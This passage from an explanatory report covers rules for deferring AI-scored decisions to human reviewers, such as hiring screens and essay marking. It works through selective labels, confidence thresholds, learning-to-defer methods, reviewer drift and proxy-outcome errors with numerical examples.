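The best policy deferred about one statement in seven, but this added only about 0.4 percentage points to accuracy. Most of the deferred statements had scores near the edges of the band, where people were hardly better than the AI.

These policies don't account for the cost of reviews. Suppose a mistake costs £40 and a review costs £4, as for the examination board. Before paying for the review, deferring a statement would save an average of about £2 with GPT-4o and about £1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so an institution with these costs would lose money by deferring the whole band with either model. With GPT-4o, it should defer only statements that score very close to 0.5, where people's 12-point advantage saves £4.80 per statement.

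The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol assumes that people would respond to its scores as they did to GPT-4o's. It also depends on the answer key. The researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### From fact-checkers to recruiters and markers

The experiment shows how to estimate V(x) and that the estimates can predict how well a deferral rule will work. The band from 0.33 to 0.69 applies only to these participants and this task. The fact-checkers saw the same short statement as the AI and could add only what they found online, whereas a recruiter may have a covering letter that the program has never processed. But the fact-checkers could often look up the answer, which is impossible when the question is whether an applicant will be a good supervisor.

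The participants also learned the correct answer after every statement, whereas a recruiter may wait a year to learn whether she was right about an applicant, or never learn. Agarwal and colleagues chose politically neutral statements and paid participants more for correct answers, but a recruiter may have priorities other than accuracy.

Professionals may also make different mistakes with the score. The fact-checkers did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the fact-checkers' neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1.

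An earlier study by Agarwal and others found the reverse among professional radiologists. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight for independent evidence, the radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's only 0.26, while the fact-checkers gave theirs 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If so, V(x) could have a different shape for experienced recruiters and markers, and their employers would need to measure it.

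### Outcomes the firm never sees

Agarwal and colleagues had an answer for every statement, but an employer normally has outcomes only for the people it hired. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives hiring, bail and lending as examples.

Suppose the firm runs no trial and follows the recruiter's verdicts on 100 applicants who score 0.4. She approves 50, and interviews show that 32 of them are suitable. The firm doesn't know how many of the 50 she rejected were suitable. The table gives two possibilities.

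| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Does the firm see the outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 32 | 18 | Yes |
| Rejected, if she is skilled | 8 | 42 | No |
| Rejected, if she chooses at random | 32 | 18 | No |

If the reviewer is skilled, 40 of the 100 applicants are suitable, as the score implies, and her review gains £12 per applicant before subtracting her pay. If she chooses at random, 64 are suitable and the program's score is far too low. The firm could then have earned £24 per applicant by interviewing everyone, but it earns £12 by following her. The same records are therefore consistent with her review gaining or losing the firm £12 per applicant.

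The missing outcomes also affect the program. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on accepted cases estimates who is suitable among the applicants a person already thought suitable, when it should estimate who is suitable among all applicants.

A common correction gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. If the firm accepts one in ten applicants of some type, each accepted applicant of that type counts ten times. This doesn't work for a type that the firm never accepts, because there are no accepted applicants to weight.

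The correction also assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded details, those the recruiter accepted are no more likely to be suitable than those she rejected. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) make a similar assumption in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* to obtain a single estimate of how accurate and fair an algorithm can be. The assumption may be reasonable when a fixed formula chose whom to accept. But a firm can't use it to measure what the recruiter adds, because it amounts to assuming that she adds nothing to the recorded details.

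De-Arteaga and colleagues propose another solution for cases that experts almost always reject: treating the experts as correct and labeling those cases accordingly. This may help train a model if the experts agree because of their knowledge and not because of a shared prejudice. But it can't test the experts, because it assumes they are right.

### Using bounds

The firm can calculate a range for the review's value without further assumptions. Between 0 and 50 of the rejected applicants could have been suitable. If the number was 8 or fewer, the review gained £12 per applicant. Each suitable applicant beyond the eighth lowers that gain by £1, because interviewing everyone would have paid more. If all 50 were suitable, the review lost £30 per applicant.

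The range from −£30 to £12 is wide, but the firm can use it to work out what it needs to find out. The review covers its £5 cost only if fewer than 15 of the 50 rejected applicants, or 30%, were suitable. The firm therefore needs only enough evidence to tell whether the true share is below 30%.

Liu and colleagues use bounds to judge whether an algorithm could become more accurate without becoming less fair. The answer can have legal consequences, because US employment discrimination law may forbid a selection procedure if another would serve the employer equally well with less discriminatory impact. An employer that measures accuracy only on the people it hired may compare the two procedures wrongly.

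### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

An applicant rejected by one recruiter might have got an interview from a more lenient one. Chen and colleagues explain how to use such differences, as earlier researchers did to study judges' bail decisions. The method requires the firm to assign applications to recruiters at random, or at least not based on unrecorded factors that affect suitability. Recruiters must also approve different shares of similar applicants, and the choice of recruiter must affect whether the firm sees an outcome but not the outcome itself.

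Suppose a colleague reviews another 100 applicants who score 0.4. He approves 60, of whom 36 are suitable. Ignoring chance differences between the groups, at least 36 in every 100 such applicants are suitable, and at most 76, if all 40 he rejected were suitable. So between 4 and 44 of the first recruiter's 50 rejected applicants were suitable, and the range for her review narrows only slightly, to between −£24 and £12.

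Chen and colleagues show that a further assumption gives a single figure. The colleague approved ten more applicants than she did and found four more who were suitable. If those ten are typical of all the applicants, 40% of the whole group is suitable, and her review gained £12. The precise assumption is that any unrecorded qualities that affect how much an applicant's chances depend on which recruiter reviews them are unrelated to suitability.

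This assumption is often implausible because marginal applicants aren't typical: they are usually weaker than the ones both recruiters accept. Chen and colleagues themselves consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong. Suppose the colleague had approved 90 applicants and found 40 suitable. Dividing the 8 extra suitable applicants by the 40 extra approvals would give an estimate that 20% of the group is suitable, but the firm has already found 40 suitable people among 100.

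The bounds don't need this assumption, and they are much more useful with such a lenient colleague, because accepting more applicants leaves fewer outcomes hidden. Between 40 and 50 applicants in 100 must be suitable, so the first recruiter's review gained between £2 and £12.

### Accepting some rejected applicants at random

The most direct solution is for the firm to interview some of the applicants the recruiter rejected. It has to choose them by lottery, because if a manager chose the most promising ones, the recruiter would appear to have rejected more suitable people than she did.

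If 16% of the applicants the reviewer rejects at a score of 0.4 are suitable, interviewing each one loses £24 on average. A hundred such interviews would cost about £2,400 and estimate the suitable share to within about seven percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 16% from 30%, the share at which her reviews no longer cover their cost.

The lottery is cheapest near the cutoff. Without the recruiter, the firm would expect to lose nothing by interviewing an applicant who scores 0.4, but £30 by interviewing one who scores 0.1. The firm is also most likely to defer the uncertain cases near the cutoff. However, the results apply only to the range of scores in the lottery. To learn about performance in the job, the firm has to hire people instead of interviewing them.

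The examination board can obtain missing outcomes more easily because failed essays stay in its files, whereas a rejected applicant goes elsewhere. The board can audit essays from every range of scores by having a panel of senior markers grade them without seeing the score or the first marker's decision. If it is willing to treat the panel's grade as the right answer, it can then estimate V(x) for its markers from essays of every kind.

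## How to set the rule that selects cases

A deferral rule picks cases before anyone has reviewed them, so it can use only what the program has, such as the logistics firm's application form and score, and not what the recruiter would find in the covering letter. The simplest rule is a pair of cutoffs on the score. The firm could also train a rule on records of past reviews, or ask the recruiter for one or two facts and let a formula decide. Both alternatives need more data than the cutoffs, so the firm should first check whether cutoffs are good enough.

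### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold, as in Chow's rule, defers every case where the estimated probability of the program's top answer is below a set level. This rule is enough if the estimates are calibrated, all mistakes are equally serious and the reviewer is equally accurate on every case.

The institution can choose the threshold by drawing a coverage-error curve from past cases with known answers. For each possible threshold, the curve shows the share of cases the program would settle and its error rate on those cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives figures for a program that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. The table restates the paper's accuracy figures as error rates.

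| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Error rate on settled cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.2% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 61.3% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

A hospital that would tolerate errors in 14% of automated cases could automate 8% of its cases. But these error rates are averages, which can mislead a hospital choosing between two thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 automates another 15% of all cases, and the program is wrong on about 47% of those. If clinicians are wrong on 40% of the same added cases, the program's average error rate of 35.7% makes it look better than the clinicians, but the hospital should keep deferring the added cases because clinicians make fewer errors on them.

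The curve also leaves out the reviewers' mistakes. The error rate for the whole system is

coverage × program's error rate on settled cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' error rate on deferred cases.

Raising the threshold can reduce the program's error rate but make the whole system worse, because reviewers may be even less accurate than the program on the cases it sends them.

### When abstaining fails to reduce error

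Sometimes a higher threshold doesn't even reduce the program's own error rate. Doku's theorem shows that raising the threshold never increases the error rate on settled cases if, and only if, there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a range of confidence in which the program is right more often than it is on all the cases above that range. Doku admits that the condition amounts to requiring that confidence "means what it should", but it is easy to check. The institution groups past cases by confidence and looks for a group on which the program did better than on the cases above it.

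Doku found a failure of this kind in a program that predicts film ratings. The program's confidence depended on how many earlier ratings it could learn from. In a test on new users, leaving out the least confident 25% of predictions lowered the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. In another test, the program learned from early ratings and predicted later ones. Leaving out the least confident 10% lowered the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but leaving out 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than keeping every prediction.

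He attributes the difference to the source of the uncertainty. Counting past ratings identifies films and users the program has little data on, but not users whose tastes have changed. An employer could have the same problem. Suppose the logistics firm's program has learned from thousands of applicants who worked in delivery depots, and the firm then installs a stock-control system that changes what supervisors do. The program may still be most confident about depot workers, although its records of them are out of date.

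A better measure of confidence can help. Doku trained five versions of the film program and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Leaving out the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small reversal along the way. Training a classifier to recognise "exceptional" cases worked less well. Its score for finding predictions with large errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from about 0.71 on the training data to about 0.62 on new data.

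Doku's evidence comes from film ratings, online shopping, advertising and hospital records, so it doesn't show how often inversion zones occur in hiring or marking. An employer or examination board would have to check its own recent cases.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold isn't enough if the reviewer is much better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects melanoma and is often wrong about a rare type without pigment. A threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising this type, the program should decide despite its uncertainty.

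Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of two kinds of case, with the following accuracy.

| Case | Program is right | Doctor is right | Rule that defers below 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma without pigment | 60% | 50% | Doctor | Program |
| Condition the doctor knows well | 85% | 97% | Program | Doctor |

The threshold rule gets 67.5% of cases right, which is worse than the 72.5% the program would get right alone. Assigning each kind of case to either the program or the human reviewer, whichever is more accurate on that kind, gets 78.5% right.

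Learning to defer trains a rule to make this choice from past cases. Madras and colleagues do it by measuring the mistakes of the whole system:

system loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × program's loss + s × reviewer's loss],

where s is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is a penalty for a wrong or badly calibrated answer, and the developer can add a charge for each review. The program's answer to a deferred case has no effect on the total. If the reviewer's loss is the same for every case, the formula reduces to the older approach with a fixed cost of rejection.

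The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly because a small adjustment to the program usually changes no decisions, so developers cannot tell whether it was in the right direction. They therefore minimise a smoother quantity, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, leads to the same decisions as minimising the number of mistakes.

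Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For each essay, the examination board's program would divide a total of 1 between "pass", "fail" and "defer", and choose the answer with the largest share. Its loss on a training essay is

−log(share given to the correct answer) − r × log(share given to "defer"),

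where r is 1 if the marker judged that essay correctly and 0 if she didn't. The program therefore always gains by giving a larger share to the correct answer, but it gains by giving a larger share to "defer" only on essays the marker got right.

With enough training, the three shares become proportional to the probability that the essay deserves to pass, the probability that it deserves to fail, and the probability that the marker is right. Suppose an essay has a 60% chance of deserving to pass, and markers are right about such essays 50% of the time. Dividing 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 by their total of 1.5 gives shares of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. The pass share is the largest, so the program passes the essay. If markers were right 90% of the time, the shares would be 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47, and the program would defer because the third share is the largest. When all mistakes are equally serious and reviews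 are free, the best possible rule is to defer whenever the marker is at least as likely to be right as the program, and the trained program's decisions match that rule.

### Whether to train the program and the rule together

The board could reach the same rule by training one model to grade essays and another to predict when the marker will be right, then comparing their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag agree that this works if the models are flexible enough, but they argue for training the two together because real models are limited. In their example, a program can separate cases only with a straight line, and an expert makes no mistakes on the larger of two groups. A program trained alone is fitted to both groups at once and probably does badly on both. With joint training, it can be fitted to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

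The disadvantage of joint training is that the program may be useless on the cases it leaves to people, and it has to decide those cases when reviewers are away. For this reason, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, consider joint training unsuitable for real workplaces. An employer whose recruiters are sometimes unavailable should probably train the two models separately, even if this makes them somewhat less accurate.

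In training, Alves and colleagues also give each past case a weight equal to the cost of getting it wrong. In the screening example, a suitable applicant would have a weight of 60 and an unsuitable one a weight of 40.

However the firm trains its rule, it needs past cases with both a reviewer's verdict and a correct answer. It usually lacks the correct answer for rejected applicants. The rule also will not reflect any goal missing from those records.

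### Asking a person for facts

Some decisions depend on several judgements, and the program may need human input on only a few of them. The institution can then ask a person for those judgements and use a formula to combine them with the program's own. This is only partial deferral, because the formula still determines the outcome.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. An AI model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of its evidence. The researchers then added human ratings of some aspects and used a formula to predict each paper's average reviewer score.

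The best aspects to ask about aren't necessarily those on which the AI is least reliable. When the formula is a weighted sum, the value of asking about one aspect is

(weight of the new information)² × (variance in the human rating that the AI's ratings can't predict).

Suppose an examination board's program judges style poorly, leaving a variance of 4, but style has a weight of only 0.5. The program judges the use of evidence better, leaving a variance of 1, but evidence has a weight of 2. The value of asking a marker about either one is its squared weight times its variance, which is 0.5² × 4 = 1 for style and 2² × 1 = 4 for evidence, so the board should ask about evidence first. Tan and colleagues found that asking where the AI and people disagreed most gave worse predictions than rules based on this kind of calculation.

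With ratings from two GPT models, human ratings of two or three aspects were enough to match predictions based on all ten human ratings. The paper's claim that 20–30% of the human information gives results comparable to full review is based on this result. With a less accurate Gemini model, it took four or five. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini directly for an overall score, it was wrong by an average of 1.9 points. A formula based only on the model's own ten ratings reduced this error to about 0.7, and adding one human rating reduced it to below 0.55, so most of the improvement came from the formula.

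Asking about the same aspects of every paper worked better than choosing different aspects for each one, because 3,400 papers weren't enough to learn the more complicated rule. An institution with a similar amount of data may do best with a short, fixed list of questions.

The researchers used a language model to extract the human ratings from finished reviews, so no one in the study answered a short list of questions. The reviewers had presumably read the whole paper. Judging two aspects properly might take a reviewer almost as long as judging all ten, so using 20% of the information may save much less than 80% of the time.

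Partial deferral is most useful when the missing fact is quick to find. If the recruiter can look up the reason for a gap in employment in two minutes, the lookup costs the firm 67 pence instead of the £5 it pays for a full review.

### When there isn't enough time for every useful review

An institution may have more cases worth reviewing than its staff can handle. Suppose 140 applicants fall in the logistics firm's deferral band, from 0.283 to 0.575, and their scores are evenly spread. Reading all their files would take 35 hours, but the recruiter has only 15, enough for 60 files.

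The firm can rank the applicants by the net value of reviewing them and send her the top 60, or it can raise the price of a review in its calculation until only 60 applicants remain. At a price of £9, the band narrows to between 0.35 and 0.475 and contains the same 60 applicants the firm would choose by ranking. Using a price is more convenient when applications arrive over several weeks, because the firm can start deferring cases before it has received them all.

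These 60 reviews gain about £630 before subtracting the recruiter's pay. Reviewing the 60 applicants with scores closest to 0.5 instead would gain about £480.

The firm can also use the price to work out what more of the recruiter's time would be worth. The next files in line would each gain almost £9, and she can read four an hour, so an extra hour is worth nearly £36. Her pay is £20 an hour, or £5 a file, so the firm should pay for more hours until the price falls to £5.

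If some files take longer to review than others, the firm should rank them by gain per minute. A half-hour review that gains £12 is a worse use of scarce time than a ten-minute review that gains £8.

### Dividing cases between several reviewers

Sending each case to the reviewer best suited to it can overload that reviewer. For example, if two markers each have time for one more essay and the same marker is best suited to both remaining essays, that marker would receive one too many.

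| | Marker A is right | Marker B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Essay 2 | 90% | 60% |

Marker A is better at both essays. If the board gives her Essay 1, where she is most accurate, Marker B has to take Essay 2, and the board can expect 1.55 correct decisions. Giving Essay 2 to Marker A and Essay 1 to Marker B raises this to 1.8. The board therefore has to consider all the essays in a batch together when it assigns them.

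Alves and colleagues assign cases to reviewers in two steps. They train a model to estimate how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then use a program that searches for the best assignment within each person's limit for the day or shift. The model needs only one reviewer's verdict on each past case, and most workplaces have such records. The limits don't affect the training, so a manager can change them every day.

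Researchers tested the method on fraud checks for bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts, and report that it reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. Real analysts may be harder to predict than simulated ones. The researchers also had the program decide only about a tenth of the cases, so the test mainly shows the benefit of dividing work well between people.

### How many decisions to check before releasing them

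Some institutions require that no more than a set share of automated decisions, such as 5%, be wrong. They then have to check enough decisions to be confident that the program meets this limit.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses a standard test to decide whether to approve a rule. Experts check a sample of the decisions the rule would release and count the errors. The institution then calculates the probability that a program that was wrong exactly 5% of the time would do at least that well by luck. To be 90% confident that fewer than 5% of released decisions are wrong, it should approve the rule only if that probability is 10% or less.

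If a program has a 5% error rate, the chance that experts find no errors in n decisions is 0.95 to the power of n, which falls below 10% at 45 decisions. Approval is much harder if they find any errors. The same program has about a 12% chance of making two or fewer errors in 100 decisions, so even two errors in 100 would be too many under a 10% limit. An institution that tests several thresholds needs a stricter standard, because one of them might pass by luck.

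The number of checks needed grows quickly as the program's error rate approaches the limit. Halving the gap requires about four times as many checks. In Cho and Sun's simulation with a 10% limit, 600 checks were enough when the true error rate was 5%, but it took 16,300 when the rate was 9%. They prove that no way of choosing which decisions to check can avoid this growth.

They also tried the method on questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit. One AI model answered each question, and another scored the answer and suggested corrections, for up to ten rounds. After 1,000 expert checks, the method approved a rule in only 3 of 30 trials and automated an average of 2.5% of questions. After 5,000 checks, it automated an average of 24.2%. The released answers were wrong only about 1.2% of the time throughout. A good rule was therefore available from the start, but 1,000 checks usually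 didn't provide enough evidence to approve it.

The numbers are large partly because the experts checked answers for three thresholds at once. The two lower thresholds released many more answers, so they accounted for most of the checks, but the strictest threshold was usually the one approved. An institution that already knows which rule it wants can save work by checking only the decisions that rule would release.

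Relying on the second AI model's scores without expert checks was riskier. A rule that released an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 automated 76.9% of questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong.

An error limit can also conflict with the net value of review. Suppose the examination board's program is wrong on 6% of a group of essays and its markers would be wrong on 10% of the same essays. A 5% limit would send those essays to the markers, who would make more mistakes at a higher cost. The board should set a limit only if it has a reason to treat the program's mistakes as worse than the markers'.

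Approval applies only to the program and the kind of cases the experts checked. If the board updates the program or changes the exam questions, it has to check again.

### When reviewers' skill changes

Designers who train a rule on last year's reviews are assuming that reviewers are as good now as they were then. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning.

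A change of that size can make a deferral band badly wrong. Suppose that by late afternoon the logistics firm's recruiter recognises only 70% of suitable applicants, down from 80%, and 60% of unsuitable ones, down from 70%. Following her decisions now pays 58p − 16 before the £5 cost, and the band shrinks from 0.283–0.575 to about 0.36–0.45. If the firm keeps using the old band, it loses money by deferring cases in more than two thirds of it. At a score of 0.3, a review that used to gain £1 now loses £3.60.

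Mou and colleagues compared a rule that ignored changes in reviewers' accuracy over a session with two that allowed for them. The task was to label images, and the simulated reviewers' accuracy changed as that of three real people had. In the simulation of the person whose accuracy changed most, 90.4% of images were labeled correctly under the rule that ignored the changes, compared with about 93.8% under the other rules. For the other two people, allowing for the changes raised accuracy by about two percentage points and one point. The gains were similar when the researchers used the three people's actual answers, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

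Most of the improvement came from learning how the reviewer's accuracy usually changes during a session. Giving the system feedback on whether her recent answers were right added at most 0.36 points when she followed her usual pattern, and somewhat more when she had an unexpected lapse. Employers may wait months to learn whether a recruiter was right, but in the meantime they can narrow the band in the afternoon if older records show that her accuracy usually falls after lunch.

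Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to decide which cases to defer.

A system that sends a reviewer fewer cases when she makes mistakes can also end up sending her too few to detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring cases just to measure how well the reviewer is doing. For the logistics firm, the cases it can defer for this purpose with the least loss are again those near a score of 0.4.

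## What changes when success is measured by a proxy

Suppose the logistics firm trains its program on one-year retention as a proxy for good work. Some good supervisors leave for better jobs, and some bad ones stay.

The proxy affects the calculation in three ways. The program learns to predict it, so a score of 0.4 now means a 40% chance of staying a year, not a 40% chance of being suitable. It shapes the payoffs that set the cutoff, because the firm values a hire by what appears in its accounts. The firm also uses it to judge reviewers, counting a recruiter's approval as correct if the person stayed.

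More data of the same kind won't reveal any of these errors. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides model building into prediction and measurement, which means choosing recorded data to stand for the target outcome. A firm can test its predictions on new records but not its measurement, because the records don't contain the target outcome. The paper lists five methods for combining human and machine decisions that assume the proxy and the target are identical, including the learning-to-defer method of Madras and colleagues.

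### The criterion problem

Personnel psychologists call this difficulty the criterion problem. A criterion is the measure of job performance they use to judge a selection test. It is deficient if it misses part of what the employer wants, and contaminated if it includes something irrelevant. Retention is deficient because it doesn't measure how a supervisor treats the crew, and contaminated because it depends partly on how many nearby warehouses are hiring.

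Managers' performance ratings are a common alternative, but they also reflect things other than performance. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes research in which about 60% of managers used an algorithm's rating of an employee when it was high, but only about 42% did when it was low. Their reluctance to use low ratings was associated with worry about damaging the relationship with the employee, not with doubts about the algorithm. A program trained on ratings from such managers would partly learn which employees they wanted to keep happy.

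*Ground(less) Truth* recommends a thought experiment called the Oracle Test for finding these problems. The firm imagines a program that predicts retention perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. It would probably worry that the program would accept a supervisor who stays for years while the crew dreads his shifts, and reject an excellent one who would leave after ten months.

### Payoffs the calculation leaves out

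A correct label can still be a poor measure of success if the decision maker has other goals. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares an algorithm with judges who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. The algorithm predicted crime by released defendants. But a judge may also care about racial inequities, or about violent crime more than other crime. If researchers score both on overall crime alone, the algorithm can look better because the judge was also pursuing other goals. The paper calls this omitted payoff bias.

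Judges deciding bail may care about goals other than the outcome an algorithm predicts. "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" partly addresses this problem by checking other outcomes. In its simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and such gains were possible while also reducing the proportion of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The judges' concern for those goals therefore probably doesn't explain the algorithm's advantage, though the check can't cover goals that no data measures.

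Omitting a small cost can move a deferral band a long way. In the screening example, advancing an unsuitable applicant costs £40 of staff time. If this figure leaves out £20 of the depot manager's time, the real loss is £60. Advancing then pays 120p − 60, and following the recruiter pays 66p − 23 after her £5 cost. The band moves from 0.283–0.575 to about 0.348–0.685. The firm has therefore been advancing, without review, applicants who score 0.65, although each review would have been worth more than it cost. Retraining the program wouldn't help, because the error is in the cost figure, not the score.

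### Correcting a noisy label

Now go back to the original payoffs and suppose that only the label is wrong. A careful study of past hires finds that 90% of suitable supervisors and 20% of unsuitable ones stay for a year. If p is an applicant's chance of being suitable, his chance of staying is

q = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, use the general form of this equation. Let α be the proxy's false positive rate, here the share of unsuitable people who stay, and β its false negative rate, the share of suitable people who leave. Then

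q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

If α and β add up to less than 1, the firm can turn this around to recover the chance it wants:

p = (q − α)/(1 − α − β).

The firm should review applicants whose chance of being suitable is between 0.283 and 0.575. In retention scores, that band runs from about 0.398 to 0.603. If the firm forgets the conversion and applies 0.283 and 0.575 directly to the retention scores, it will unnecessarily review applicants who score between 0.283 and about 0.398, and fail to review those who score between 0.575 and about 0.603.

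| Retention score | Chance of being suitable | Uncorrected rule | Correct decision | Loss per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.07 | Reject | Reject | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.14 | Defer | Reject | £8.43 |
| 0.35 | 0.21 | Defer | Reject | £4.14 |
| 0.45 | 0.36 | Defer | Defer | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | Advance | Defer | £1.29 |
| 0.65 | 0.64 | Advance | Advance | 0 |

The recruiter needlessly reads the files of everyone who scores between 0.283 and 0.398. If scores are evenly spread, that is nearly two fifths of her work, and reading each of those files costs the firm about £5 on average. The program also advances people who score between 0.575 and 0.603, whose files she should have read. There are fewer of these people, and each costs the firm less than £1 on average.

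The noise doesn't change the order of the applicants, because q always rises with p. A firm that hires the 50 highest scorers would therefore choose the same people with or without the correction. The correction matters to a firm with a deferral band because that firm bases its cutoffs on payoffs, which depend on an applicant's actual chance of being suitable.

### When the proxy becomes the yardstick

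The corrected band still relies on knowing that the recruiter recognises 80% of suitable applicants and 70% of unsuitable ones. Suppose the firm measures her accuracy against retention instead of suitability. It hires 1,000 applicants who score 0.48, whatever her verdict, and waits a year to see who stays. Each has a 40% chance of being suitable, the probability at which her review is most useful.

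| | Stay a year | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, and she approved them | 288 | 32 |
| Unsuitable, and she approved them | 36 | 144 |
| All 1,000 applicants | 480 | 520 |

The firm counts each person who stays as a £60 gain and each one who leaves as a £40 loss. By that count, following her verdicts would have earned £12.40 per applicant and advancing everyone would have earned £8. Her review appears to add £4.40, which is less than its £5 cost, so the firm stops deferring these applicants and advances them all.

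In fact, her review adds £12 per applicant. Advancing everyone earns nothing on average, but it looks profitable when measured by retention because 120 of the 600 unsuitable people stay. The 32 suitable people who leave also count against the recruiter. This example assumes that, among equally suitable people, her verdict is unrelated to who stays. If she favored people who stay in jobs whether or not they do them well, retention would overstate her value.

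Rewarding her for retention would encourage her to do that, perhaps by favoring applicants with few other options. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) examines a similar problem with chief executives. Citing Holmström and Milgrom (1991), it explains that strong incentives on well-measured results can make a manager neglect badly measured ones. It proposes appointing managers who personally care about the badly measured results, so that the board can safely reward the well-measured ones. The model doesn't cover recruiters, but it suggests that a firm with a retention bonus might choose reviewers who care how supervisors treat a crew.

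### When error rates differ between groups

The conversion from q to p assumes that α and β don't vary with anything else the firm knows about an applicant. Suppose the figures so far came from a rural depot with few other employers nearby. At a city depot, people of both kinds leave more often.

| | Rural depot | City depot |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people who stay | 90% | 60% |
| Unsuitable people who stay | 20% | 10% |
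| Retention score of an applicant with a 40% chance of being suitable | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Correct deferral band in retention scores | 0.398–0.603 | 0.242–0.388 |

The two bands don't overlap. If the firm uses the rural band everywhere, it rejects the city applicant at 0.30 without review, although no file is more worth reading. A city applicant who scores 0.45 has a 70% chance of being suitable and should advance, but the program sends him to the recruiter. It never advances any city applicant, because even one who is certain to be suitable scores only 0.60.

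Differences between a proxy and what it is meant to measure have caused harm in US healthcare. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that Obermeyer and others uncovered in 2019, in which a program to select patients for extra care used predicted costs as a proxy for medical need. Black patients often incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, so such a program can put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

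The decision can also change the proxy's error rates. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the healthcare case and found that cost had a false positive rate of 0.37 among patients outside the extra-care program and 0.64 among those enrolled. The false negative rates were 0.39 and 0.13, respectively. At these rates, a patient with a 50% chance of high need has a 49% chance of high recorded costs if he isn't enrolled, and about 76% if he is. Closer medical supervision probably raises enrolled patients' costs whatever their need. Similarly, if managers give extra coaching to the people a recruiter recommended, those people may stay longer, making her judgement look better than it was.

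The logistics firm can give each depot its own band. It can't set separate bands by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, because the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for these groups on employment tests. If retention is a worse measure for women than for men, a US employer should look for another measure.

### When the label is a human mark

The only outcome an examination board can usually record is a marker's grade. The program learns from past grades, so its score estimates the probability that a marker would pass the essay, not the probability that the essay deserves to pass. If the board also judges the marker's accuracy against her own grade, it will always count her as correct.

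Earlier, the board deferred an essay when the program's chance of being wrong exceeded 0.2, the sum of the markers' 10% error rate and the cost ratio of 0.1. If the markers' grades are counted as correct by definition, their error rate appears to be zero and the threshold falls to 0.1. The band of predicted probabilities in which the board defers essays then widens from 0.2–0.8 to 0.1–0.9.

The scores also differ. If p is the chance that an essay deserves to pass, the chance that a marker passes it is 0.1 + 0.8p, which always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The board would therefore defer almost every essay. The correct deferral band for these scores is 0.26 to 0.74.

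A second marker helps considerably if she grades a sample of essays without seeing the first grade. Two markers who each make mistakes on 10% of essays, independently of each other, agree on 82% of them, so each appears to be wrong 18% of the time when judged by the other's grades. Using that figure, the board would defer essays scored between 0.28 and 0.72, which is close to the correct range.

But this depends on the two markers making separate mistakes. If both think a history essay written as a dialogue is frivolous, they will agree and both be wrong. *Ground(less) Truth* distinguishes a measure's reliability, which is roughly its consistency, from its validity, which is whether it captures the intended quality. Adding markers improves reliability. The majority grade of three markers who err independently would be wrong on only 2.8% of essays, but a fault all three share would remain.

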